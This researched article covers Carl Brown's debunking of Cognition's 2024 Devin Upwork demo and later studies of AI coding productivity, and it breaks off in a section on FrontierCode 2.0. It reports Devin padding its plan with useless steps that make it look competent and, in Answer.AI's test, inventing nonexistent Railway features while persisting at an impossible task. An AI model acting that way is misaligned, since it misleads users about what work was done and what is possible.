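# Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs and His Criticism of Claims about AI Coding Agents

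## Who Carl Brown is and what Cognition claimed for Devin

Carl Brown is a software developer who runs Internet of Bugs, a YouTube channel about software careers, software quality and AI that writes code. In April 2024 he published a 25-minute video disputing a demonstration of Devin, a product that the start-up Cognition had launched four weeks earlier as the "first AI software engineer". The video made the channel widely known. Brown writes code with AI himself but objects to false or inflated claims about it.

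### Career, channel and newsletter

Brown has worked as a developer for more than 37 years, at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and several start-ups, according to freeCodeCamp, an organisation that teaches programming. In June 2025 he appeared on Better Offline, a podcast by the technology critic Ed Zitron. In 2026 freeCodeCamp's founder, Quincy Larson, interviewed him about the hype around AI coding tools, their usefulness, and consulting as an option for older programmers whom employers pass over.

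A good deal of what Brown says about AI rests on that experience. When JPMorgan Chase announced in March 2025 that a coding assistant had made its engineers up to 20% more efficient, he replied that after 35 years in the job he still didn't know how to measure a programmer's efficiency. Such experience is good evidence about how software teams work, but weaker evidence about what a particular AI model can do, which requires testing. His Devin video depends much less on his authority, because he went through Cognition's recording frame by frame and other programmers could do the same.

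In November 2025 the channel page of Internet of Bugs listed 53 videos and about 86,000 subscribers. The Devin video had about 540,000 views, more than twice as many as any other. Brown also wrote a newsletter, which ran for eight issues from 10 February to 10 April 2025. In the first issue, Brown (2025) said he did not want his channel to react to the news every week, and that he would use the newsletter for what did not fit into videos: new information about old topics, research he had cut from a script, and answers to viewers who asked his opinion on a headline. Many of those headlines were about AI, so the newsletter is a fairly full record of his views on it in early 2025.

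### How a coding agent works

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text and code that produces new text or code in response to a request. It doesn't run the code itself, so a person has to copy it into a project, run it, read any error message and go back to the model with another request. A coding agent, such as Devin, is an LLM that can also run commands, edit files and react to the results, so it can carry out a software task in many steps.

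Most of this work happens in a repository, the collection of a software project's files. A repository usually has a README, a file that explains how to run the project. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, users report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an "issue". A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the people in charge of the project decide whether to accept it.

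Benchmarks and Upwork come up throughout the argument over Devin. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Upwork is a website where clients post freelance jobs and pay the people they choose to do them. A benchmark score comes from an automatic check that the AI's developer can run alone. A paid Upwork job would be a very different kind of evidence, because it would mean that a stranger with money at stake had looked at the work and accepted it.

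### What Cognition claimed in March 2024

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition in November 2023, and the company worked in secret until it presented Devin on 12 March 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, chief executive Wu (2024) called Devin "a tireless, skilled teammate" and said it could plan and carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. Cognition had given it a programmer's ordinary tools (a command line, a code editor and a web browser) inside an isolated computing environment. In short demonstrations, Devin built a website that simulates the Game of Life, a mathematical toy, and put it online, fixed a bug in an open-source book on competitive programming, and set up further training of a language model, given only a link to a repository.

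The post also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues it was given on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real GitHub issues. The best earlier system working under similar conditions had resolved 1.96%, and the best earlier model had resolved 4.80% when the testers told it which files to edit. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days later, describes the procedure in detail. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 issues from popular projects written in Python, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. Each pull request included at least one unit test, a small automatic check, that failed before the change and passed after it. The system being tested gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood at the time, and must write its own change. It gets credit only if all the tests then pass.

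Cognition ran Devin on 570 issues, a random quarter of the set, and Devin resolved 79 of them. Devin had a standard prompt, no human help and at most 45 minutes for each issue. Cognition removed the later history of every repository so that Devin could not look up the real fix.

Both earlier figures are for Anthropic's Claude 2, which had to write its change without testing it, while Devin could run its code and fix it when it failed. In one case Devin followed a mistaken suggestion in the issue, got errors from the tests and then repaired its edit. Cognition reported that 72% of the successful runs took more than ten minutes, and inferred that being able to try again helped. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects the difference between an agent and an LLM working alone, and the figures don't separate that from any advantage in the underlying model. Cognition acknowledged that neither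 earlier figure was strictly comparable, compared Devin with the higher one, and published Devin's code changes for others to inspect.

The score was therefore a real and well-documented advance, but Devin still failed on 491 of the 570 issues, some by a wide margin. When asked to correct how a mathematics library compares rounded numbers, for example, it edited the wrong part of the program and changed one comparison operator where four needed changing. It is hard to see how a success rate of about one in seven, on tasks someone else had already defined, could justify the title of software engineer.

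Cognition offered far less support for its claim about Upwork, and the wording of the claim varied. Wu wrote that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork "and it could do those too", above a video in which Devin runs a computer vision model (a program that recognises things in images) and compiles a report. On X, Cognition (2024) announced that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork" and had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies. Neither text mentions money, but the company described the video as a chance to watch Devin get paid for doing work. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* gives the video's title as "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle". A reader who saw both texts and the video could reasonably conclude that Devin was already working as a paid freelancer.

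One launch video, in which Devin fixes a bug, had more than 30 million views by January 2026, according to Yuan and Chen's *Cognition*, a company profile for the investment researchers Contrary Research. News sites also repeated Cognition's claims. Outlook Business repeated Cognition's sentence about completed Upwork jobs word for word, and 80 Level later wrote that the Upwork demonstration had made software engineers fear for their jobs.

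### Why Brown answered, and what he means by hype

Brown posted his reply on 9 April 2024. In the video's description, he accused Cognition of lying when it said that the recording showed Devin completing and getting paid for freelance jobs, since "it didn't show that at all" (Internet of Bugs, 2024). He found the shortfall unremarkable given the state of the technology, and wrote that he would not normally have bothered with it. He said he made an exception because the company had said something untrue about what Devin could do, a lot of people had repeated it without question, and as a result many people outside the profession had come to believe that AI might soon replace programmers.

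"Lied" is a strong word because it implies that Cognition knew the statement was false. Brown's analysis can show only that the recording does not support the statement. But a company knows whether a client has paid it, so an innocent mistake about that is hard to imagine, unless someone wrote a careless caption and nobody checked it.

Brown's complaint extends beyond Cognition. He asked companies to tell the truth about their products, and he asked journalists, bloggers and influencers to check a claim before repeating it, to ask someone who knows if they cannot judge it themselves, and otherwise not to repeat it. This standard is modest, since anyone who had compared the client's job posting with the work in the video could have seen that they did not match.

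Brown uses the word "hype" freely in the newsletter without defining it. His examples cover three different faults, which should be kept separate because a reader has to check each one differently.

The plainest is a false statement. In the issue of 24 February 2025, Brown discussed headlines claiming that AI had earned $400,000 on Upwork. Nobody had paid an AI anything. OpenAI researchers had built a benchmark called SWE-Lancer from more than 1,400 old Upwork tasks, and they scored each model by adding up what clients had paid human freelancers for the tasks it solved. The models did not bid for work or talk to clients, and the prompt included the answers to any questions the original freelancer had asked. Brown blamed the headlines and called the benchmark itself better than any other he had seen.

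A week earlier, Brown had criticized the overstatement of a true result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company's model o3 ranked as the 175th best competitive programmer in the world, that an internal model ranked about 50th, and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. Competitive programmers race to solve short, well-defined puzzles. Brown did not dispute the ranking, but he objected to treating it as a ranking of programmers in general, because skill at such puzzles does not make someone a good developer. This charge is more open to argument than the one about the $400,000, because its fairness depends on what a developer's job involves. Brown also asserted that the models had trained on the puzzles, but gave no evidence for this in that issue.

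In April 2025 Brown discussed a remark by Avlok Kohli, the chief executive of AngelList, a company that helps young firms raise money. Kohli had said on Equity, a podcast about investing, that "every software company is an AI company now". Brown had no doubt that the world looks like that to an investor, who hears about little else. But most of the reposts he had seen didn't mention investing, and without that context the remark reads as a description of the whole software industry.

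Brown is sometimes more suspicious than his evidence warrants. In the same April issue he discussed a claim by Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that AI had written 95% of the code at about a quarter of its current companies. Brown guessed that Tan meant programmers were using an editor that completes their lines for them, which would make the claim less impressive. He called this by far the most plausible reading, though he admitted that he did not know what Tan had meant.

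### Brown's own use of coding AI

Brown's criticism does not come from distaste for the tools. Before the video that made his name, he published one titled "No, Devin is not a Software Engineer. but it *is* really cool." In the critical video, as quoted in Futurism's *Blame Devin*, he called what Devin had done "kind of impressive", though not as a response to the Upwork job or when compared with the claim about payment. In February 2025, when people who had paid for Devin reported poor results, Brown wrote that he was surprised at how badly it was doing. He had thought it perfectly reasonable to expect an LLM to be able to debug code.

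In other videos, he learns a machine-learning library with help from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and has four AI systems build the same web server to compare the results. On 17 March 2025, Brown said he was no fan of vibe coding, which means building software by prompting an AI repeatedly without reading the code it writes, for any program that has to run more than once. A week later, he described one case in which it saved him a lot of time, which was writing what programmers call a spike, a quick experimental program meant only to show how something works. He would keep prompting the AI, ignoring the code, until the spike did what he wanted. Then he took the code apart to understand it, rebuilt the useful pieces inside his real project and threw the rest away.

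He has also publicly changed his mind, or at least softened his position. In the spring of 2024 he claimed in a title that an AI like Devin could "NEVER" replace mid-level and senior software engineers. A later title, about OpenAI's model o1, reads "ChatGPT-O1 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that."

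## What the Devin demonstration showed and what it did not

To earn a fee on Upwork, a freelancer has to write code that works, deliver what the client asked for, and get the client to pay. Working code can still be useless to the client, and a client can receive good work and never pay for it. Cognition conflated these steps in its video. It showed Devin writing code and getting a program to run, but the description underneath read, "Watch Devin make money taking on messy Upwork tasks!"

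Brown called his reply *Debunking Devin*. The timed chapter list that Internet of Bugs published with it gives the order of his argument. The details of Devin's code and commands come from viewers' summaries, not a transcript. These summaries agree with the press reports on the main points.

### The job the client posted

Brown spends most of the first ten minutes of his video discussing the job, before he turns to what Devin did. The client wanted to use existing computer vision models that detect road damage. The posting, as 80 Level quotes it, began by saying the client wanted to "make inferences" with the models in a certain repository, which means feeding them images and collecting their predictions. It then asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", so the client wanted a document. An EC2 instance is a server rented from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing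 business. The posting ended by asking for an estimate.

Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence and told it to "figure it out". Devin never received the request for instructions, so blaming it for not writing them would be unfair. But Cognition could not then say that Devin had done the job.

Brown also discussed what a freelancer would have to find out before starting. Upwork has no equivalent of a request for proposals, the document in which a large buyer sets out exactly what it wants, so a human freelancer has to work out the missing details, usually by asking the client. Cognition's demonstration skipped this stage. Someone at the company had chosen the posting, decided which part mattered and passed that part to Devin.

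### What Devin did instead

The recording shows Devin running into errors, opening files and correcting them, but Brown found that those files weren't in the client's repository. He concluded that Devin had written them itself and was fixing its own mistakes, not repairing the client's code as a casual viewer would assume. According to one viewer's summary, some of the mistakes were ones no human programmer would have made. Devansh, a machine learning engineer whose analysis 80 Level also used, found the same thing as Brown. The conclusion is hard to avoid, since Devin was writing the code in that session and anyone could check the public repository for the files.

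Programmers routinely fix their own mistakes, so there is nothing wrong with an agent doing the same. But this is much less impressive than finding faults in someone else's project, and the video did not make clear which of the two Devin was doing.

Devin hardly needed to write any code. The repository's README already listed the commands for running the models, and Brown found that they still worked after he changed one line, although the project was old. Devin missed this and wrote its own code, including a loop that reads a file piece by piece and joins the pieces together. A programmer using an older language such as C might have to write that loop by hand, but Python has ready-made functions for it. One of Devin's commands took the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those five lines, so the second step changed nothing. Such steps did no harm, but they lengthened a plan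 full of ticked boxes, and Brown put them in his chapter list under "useless things that make Devin look competent".

Brown then did the work himself in about 36 minutes and posted the uncut recording. Judging by the timestamps, Devin's session lasted at least six hours and perhaps more than a day. The comparison probably favors Brown somewhat, but not by enough to explain a tenfold difference. Devin's time includes any it spent waiting, and Brown had presumably learned a good deal about the task from studying Cognition's video. He also describes his run as a replication of what Devin tried to do, so the 36 minutes may not include writing up instructions for the client.

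Devin produced a working model and a report on its output, which is what Brown meant when he called the result "kind of impressive". In March 2024, it was new for an agent to start from a link, set up an old machine learning project and recover from its own errors. The demonstration showed that Devin could get code working, if clumsily. It did not show Devin delivering what the client wanted. It also showed no payment, which a viewer can confirm without knowing how to program.

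### The job's author, the press and Cognition

Soon afterwards Felipe, who runs the YouTube channel Computer Vision Engineer, posted a video titled "Devin didn't solve my computer vision project". Brown identified him as the person who had posted the Upwork job, and added a link at the top of the description of his own video, urging people to watch Felipe's. According to 80 Level, Felipe had been unable to find software versions that worked together and wanted a freelancer to solve that problem. He asked for instructions because he needed to run the models on his own server, and a report from someone else's machine would not have helped him.

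Brown's account spread quickly among programmers. Santo (2024) opened the 15 April episode of the podcast Changelog News with it, under the headline "Devin's Upwork 'side hustle' exposed". No reply to Brown from Cognition is known. Cognition's blog lists no posts between the benchmark report of 15 March and a product update on 5 June 2024.

### Objections to Brown's criticism

Companies pick flattering moments for their promotional videos, and most viewers expect this. 80 Level conceded as much, even though Devansh had spotted the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, which suggests that someone had looked for this kind of job. But selection can only choose among things that happened, so it doesn't explain a payment that the video never shows. And if Cognition could take any job on the site and took one whose README already contained the answer, Devin's trouble with it is a bad sign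 for harder ones.

Some viewers defended the people who made the video, pointing out that the false sentence was in the description and that the engineer who narrates the footage may have had no say in it. That may well be fair to the engineer, but it does little to excuse the company, which published both the video and the description and had also announced on X that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork.

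Others thought it wrong to judge Devin by a promotional clip while ignoring the early users who had praised it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had called Devin "a quantum leap over known past efforts" at tasks with many steps, though he wrote as a commentator and not as a user. Such praise is relevant to how useful Devin was, which a video about one job could not settle, but not to whether a client paid. Outsiders also could not easily check such praise in April 2024, because Cognition was letting only selected people use Devin.

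The strongest objection to Brown's time comparison is that an agent that takes a day to do an hour's work may still be worth having if it costs a small fraction of an engineer's wage and nobody has to watch it. Brown later gave this some support when he wrote in April 2025 that how fast you write code "is no measure of quality or competency". He was responding to Garry Tan's claim about start-ups whose code AI had mostly written, but the remark applies to slow agents as well. The objection leaves out the time of the person who has to read the agent's code, decide whether to trust it and redo it if it is wrong. Whether a slow agent saves money depends mostly on how often the code has to be redone, and one recording can't show that.

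### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Cognition opened Devin to paying customers in December 2024, starting at $500 a month, and better evidence of what it could do soon followed. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported on 20 tasks they had given the agent. All three were data scientists at Answer.AI, a research and development lab founded by Jeremy Howard and Eric Ries. They had started out hopeful, writing that if Devin delivered even half of what Cognition promised, it could transform how they worked.

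Devin did well at first. It copied data from Notion, an app for notes and databases, into a Google spreadsheet, and guided the user through Google's menus to set up the necessary access. The job took about an hour but only a few minutes of human attention. Whitaker, working entirely from a phone, then had Devin build a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Devin's only later success was a set of research notes on building a chatbot, and the code in those notes was not fully correct. The results are listed below by the lab's own categories.

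| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Husain and colleagues said they could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. There may be one in the table, where Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing work. That would matter because most professional programming involves existing work. But Devin succeeded at only three of the 20 tasks, and if those successes were distributed at random, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that none fell among those nine.

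Several of the failures resemble what Brown had found in the Upwork video. When asked to generate test data and upload it to a monitoring service, Devin wrote layers of needless code, and the team gave up and did the job step by step in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. When asked for a simple colour theme for a web page, it produced one that looked fine, but when someone tried to change it, the theme turned out to have no effect and the colours on the screen were the defaults. When asked to collect an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar, it got stuck trying to interpret the web page and never recovered.

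Devin also did not always stop when a task was impossible. The team asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway. Railway does not allow this, but Devin spent more than a day trying and invented Railway features that don't exist. The testers admitted that the task was ill-defined and marked it inconclusive, but a human contractor would probably have reported within hours that it couldn't be done.

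One case is relevant to the argument that slow agents are cheap. A team member wanted an application to warn users when their input conflicted with values in a database. After several hours of trying to get Devin's version to work, the tester abandoned it and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. The agent's slowness hardly mattered because the main expense was human time. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could manage were so small and well-defined that it was quicker to do them without it.

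The test was limited because the same three people chose the tasks, prompted Devin and judged the results. Three of the 14 failures also involved nbdev, a specialised programming tool that the lab relies on. Devin had the documentation, but a company with more conventional software might have had better results. A footnote in the testers' report says that Brown's video had decisively debunked the Upwork demonstration, but the main text twice describes Devin as completing an Upwork bounty.

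Still, these were paying users with real work to do, and their report came out a month before Brown said he was surprised by Devin's poor results. Cognition did not respond to a request for comment from The Register, which covered the test in *'First AI software engineer' is bad at its job* (2025).

The best score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark that Cognition had used, meanwhile rose from 0.33% in October 2023 to 55% at the start of 2025, according to *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, an essay by a Stanford researcher who builds and evaluates agents. The essay contrasts this rise with Answer.AI's three successes in 20 and finds a growing gap between benchmark results and user satisfaction.

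### Devin since then

Devin has changed since Answer.AI tested it. It has always combined several models, which at one time included OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Cognition replaces them as better ones appear. *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, a customer story published by Anthropic, one of the suppliers, reports that merged pull requests rose 3.5-fold after Cognition adopted Claude Sonnet 3.6. After moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition advertised a version of Devin that was more than twice as fast. It also said that customers were using Devin to move old programs to a newer version of Microsoft's .NET platform in as little as two weeks, work that had once taken months. Suppliers and vendors choose their best figures, so these reports can't replace a repeat of Answer.AI's test, but they do show that a verdict on Devin goes out of date quickly.

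In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents over days or weeks. In *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, Shao (2026) describes a Bot that is told to make an Android version of an iPhone app. It divides the work among Devin agents and updates the new app as the original changes. Bots also join a team's chat, remember earlier discussions and, according to the company, contact someone when they are stuck or need a decision. The 2024 Upwork demonstration left out this kind of exchange with the client, and in the Railway case Devin kept working for a day without it.

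Cognition says there is still a role for programmers. "It's always up to the human where we're driving to," Wu told Fortune. Cognition's website still calls Devin the first autonomous software engineer, one that "plans, writes, tests, and ships production code on its own". The site also says that technology should expand what people can do, "not by replacing meaningful work" but by working alongside them, and that engineers will work more like architects while agents handle the repetitive parts. This is closer to Brown's view of the tools than the reaction to the 2024 launch was, though a company that sells to engineering departments has good reason to say so.

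Customers now pay for Devin on a large scale. Cognition announced in September 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. In October, Jane Fraser, the chief executive of Citigroup, said that 14,000 of the bank's engineers use Devin and that it had made in-house development more efficient. She added that bringing work in-house had cut the bank's spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year. Her account is stronger evidence than anything in a promotional video because she was speaking to investors as a customer. A bank probably would not give so many engineers a tool that failed 14 times in 20.

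Even so, revenue and headcounts don't measure how often Devin succeeds or how much correction its code needs. Cognition also says that Devin writes 89% of the code its own engineers submit, a figure relayed by the Chinese technology column 铑科技 (2026) in *三个华裔95后，让人类程序员无路可退？*, but that doesn't measure either one. Cognition has since turned to code quality. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Lu, Pan and colleagues (June 2026), presents a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's code.

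Brown's verdict on the 2024 video stands however these questions turn out, because it concerned what one recording showed and what one company said about it. The footage shows no payment, and later improvements in Devin can't change that. For the same reason, his verdict isn't evidence of what Devin can do today. A fair test would be to give the current version Felipe's whole posting, let it ask him questions, and see whether he could run the models from the instructions it wrote.

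## Why Brown says that writing code is not software engineering

Felipe's Upwork job required very little new code and a lot of work to find out what he needed. Brown thinks much of the profession is like this, and his wider argument about AI and programmers starts from that view.

The argument has two premises. The first is that engineering is largely working out what people need, making judgements and keeping systems running for years. The second is that AI writes low-level code, such as a single function or a routine fix, much better than it does any of those things. It follows that AI can take over a lot of coding without replacing the engineer. Brown never sets the argument out in this form, but its parts recur throughout his newsletter. In February 2025 he wrote that LLMs can "replace some lower level code writing now" but still fail at judgement calls. In April he recommended an MIT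 Technology Review article as the closest he had seen to his own view. Its message was that AI will make developers' judgement more important.

Brown's March 2025 criticism of the "twelve-factor app", a popular set of rules for building web services, shows what he means by judgement, though it has nothing to do with AI. He described a service that handles heavy traffic by starting more and more servers, until together they overwhelm the database. The cloud provider's solution is to sell the customer a bigger database. Brown would first ask whether paying and free customers could run on separate systems, so that only the free ones get slow service at busy times. The right choice depends on what the company has promised, to whom, and how much it is willing to spend, which nobody could learn from the code.

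Requirements can be just as hard to see. Brown's 2026 interview with freeCodeCamp touched on "Falsehoods programmers believe about names", a well-known list of mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that everyone has exactly one full name. A client who orders a sign-up form won't mention the exceptions, and a programmer who doesn't think of them will write a form that passes every test but rejects real users.

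Brown's conclusion may not last, because AI can improve at both coding and judgement even if it remains worse at judgement. A company may also need fewer engineers even if no AI can do an engineer's whole job, so his argument is a better reason to expect the occupation to survive than to expect any particular job to. If coding took up 40% of a ten-person team's time and AI did all of it, the company would need only six people unless it found more work for the team.

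### The man in *Memento* and the growth of duplicate code

Brown calls one theme of his videos "Coding AIs are the Memento Guy". In the film *Memento* (2000), a man who cannot form new memories hunts for his wife's killer using photographs, notes and tattoos. An LLM is similarly limited: training gives it a large stock of general knowledge, but it normally learns nothing lasting from the work it does for a user and has only the text in front of it to go on. By contrast, an engineer who has spent three years on a system remembers why an odd-looking line is there and what broke the last time someone removed it.

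In February 2025 Brown followed up the comparison by citing a paper in the British Medical Journal, in which LLMs did as badly as people with some degree of dementia on a test that doctors use to detect cognitive decline. Brown made clear that the models do not get worse over time. The paper is weak support for the comparison, because a low score that indicates illness in a person needn't mean the same thing in a program, and the test has nothing to do with code.

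Coding agents have since gained some substitutes for memory. They search a repository before editing it and write notes for later sessions, and Cognition's Devin Bots keep a record of earlier discussions. But the man in the film has notes too, and other characters exploit him because he has to trust whatever is written in them. How well the comparison still fits an agent depends on how good its records are.

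Brown gave a more practical version of the problem in the same issue. GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, had just published a report with "4x Growth in Code Clones" in its title. Code clones are stretches of code that repeat code found elsewhere. Brown said they arise because an AI asked for some code doesn't check whether the project already contains it, and writes a new version with its own quirks. Suppose an online shop has four functions in different places that calculate sales tax, instead of one. When the rules change, a programmer has to find and correct all four, and may well miss one. Brown said he was ashamed that this had not occurred to him before.

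A fourfold rise is striking, but a trend alone cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in programming over the same years. GitClear also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about their code. By his own standards, Brown should have been warier of GitClear's finding. Three weeks later he dismissed an article by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, because the article defined technical debt as whatever the company's product measured.

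### Brown's formula for efficiency

Technical debt is the future work that hasty or poor code creates for those who must fix and maintain it. Brown put it at the centre of his reply to JPMorgan Chase's claim about its coding assistant. On 17 March 2025 he wrote that a programmer's efficiency comes down to three factors:

efficiency = (tasks accomplished − technical debt incurred) / time elapsed

The subtraction works only if tasks and debt are measured in the same unit. The following invented example uses hours. A task counts as the hours a competent developer would need to do it without AI, and debt counts as the hours someone will later spend fixing problems.

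If a developer does 40 hours' worth of tasks in a 40-hour week and creates 5 hours of debt, the score is (40 − 5) / 40 = 0.875. With AI, the same developer does 80 hours' worth of tasks in the same week. If debt also doubles, to 10 hours, the score doubles to 1.75. AI lowers the score only if debt exceeds 45 hours, since (80 − 45) / 40 = 0.875. That is nine times as much debt as before, or four and a half times as much per task. Code that nobody understands could perhaps create that much debt, but the threshold is high. It is much lower when AI helps less. If AI raises output by only 12%, to 44.8 hours' worth of tasks, the developer is less efficient than before if debt exceeds 9.8 hours.

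The formula counts an hour of repairs next year the same as an hour saved today. It also leaves out changes in technical debt, which can grow as more code comes to depend on the faulty part, or disappear if the company scraps the product. Better AI might make old debt easier to fix.

The larger difficulty is measurement. Time is easy to record, and the size of a task can be estimated, though different methods give different results. Debt is invisible until something breaks or someone needs to change the code. Brown wrote that a company could, in theory, trace each bug back to the code that caused it and add up the hours spent on fixes, but he had never seen a serious attempt to do this. JPMorgan could not have done it, because too little time had passed for the bugs to surface. He suspected that the bank's figure was "investor-directed happy talk", like BP's claim that it needed 70% fewer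 coders.

This reasoning also weakens confident claims that AI makes things worse. In the same issue, Brown wrote that he expected companies that rely heavily on AI-generated code to have "a lot of debt to clean up", and added that they might never admit it. But if JPMorgan could not know how much debt its assistant had created, Brown could not know how much these companies would have. He called this an expectation, but it is hard to test if the companies never admit to the debt.

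In April 2025 Brown made a guess that will be easier to check. Slightly more than half of the companies that Y Combinator has backed are still operating after ten years, and he guessed that the then-current batch, with its AI-written code, would do worse. Anyone will be able to look up the result, though it will take years to arrive and start-ups fail for many reasons besides bad code.

### Where vibe coding makes sense

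The formula also explains why Brown recommends vibe coding for spikes, which are throwaway experiments, though he otherwise thinks it is a bad idea. Nobody has to maintain a spike, so it creates hardly any debt, and speed is nearly all that matters.

Brown draws the line at anything that has to run more than once, which is a little too strict if taken literally. A script that sorts someone's holiday photos every month would cross that line, though a mistake in it would do little harm. The amount of harm a failure would cause seems a better guide than the number of runs.

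Brown's example of vibe coding gone wrong was a recipe app launched by a Y Combinator partner. According to 404 Media, the app gave out a recipe for cyanide ice cream. The code may not have been at fault. Probably nobody had thought to tell the app to refuse poisons, and someone who read every line of the code might still not have thought of it. The case therefore illustrates Brown's point about unstated needs better than his point about code quality.

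He also objected to people calling any code an LLM writes "vibe coding". The distinction matters because professional developers who use AI often read the code or send it to a colleague for review, and most of the research published in 2026 is about these developers.

### How much of the extra code becomes software

If coding is only part of the job, speeding up coding should speed up the whole job by much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

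Developers who used all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes), but worked in only 1.5 times as many repositories and published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions of a program). The economists attribute the smaller increases to delays in later human work, such as reviewing changes and launching a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

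A simple version of their model shows how strong that limit is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human work that follows it, both starting at 1 and, as an assumption made here for illustration, weighted equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

The gap between commits and releases is somewhat smaller than it looks. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. The 30% rise in releases should therefore be compared with the 140% rise in commits from the other two kinds of tool, not with the full 180%. A release can also contain any number of improvements, so a developer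 may deliver more without releasing more often.

App store data offer a check on this. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and in Chrome's Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them, and they did not cover software that companies build for their own use.

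These results support the premise that engineering is much more than coding, but they are less useful for judging whether the rest of the work requires judgement. Demirer told Eastwood that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI does badly, and suggested that AI could cut the red tape around approvals. Brown's argument depends on the remaining work being difficult, but some of it may only be slow.

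### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that merged pull requests per engineer should double within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for trends affecting everyone.

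The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers' main estimate is that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold rise, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. That makes some of Brown's remarks from April 2025 look dated. He had guessed that Garry Tan's figure of 95% AI-written code at some start-ups meant little more than autocomplete. He had also dismissed a warning by Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, that AI could replace developers' coding work within two years, reading it as a sign of Amazon's attitude to its staff. Garman gave that warning in August 2024, and at this company it had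 largely come true by April 2026. But the company still had developers and still needed them, much as Brown's argument predicts. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold while output per person had roughly doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code, including some managers who had previously written little.

The study also bears on Brown's premise that AI is worse at maintaining systems than at writing new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. According to He and colleagues, the pattern fits an earlier trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. In the invented example, a few extra hours of debt wipe out the benefit of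 a 12% gain.

Human reviewers, meanwhile, could not keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI did more of the reviewing and covered 84% of pull requests by the end. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, found that humans reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared in figures weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

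Quality did not visibly suffer, though it should have if human judgement in review mattered as much as Brown's argument suggests. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence so far against Brown's expectation of a mess to clean up, but it covers only failures that show up quickly. The measures, according to He and colleagues, miss maintainability, which is where technical debt would be. In the earlier research they survey, some studies found that AI-generated code adds technical debt, while one controlled experiment found that later developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI's help.

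### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Devin's maker Cognition, is the most direct test of the premise that AI codes better than it judges. It succeeds the benchmark that Lu and colleagues presented in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from projects they run, spending over 40 hours on each. They wrote criteria for whether they would merge a change, covering its design as well as whether it works. A change scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points.

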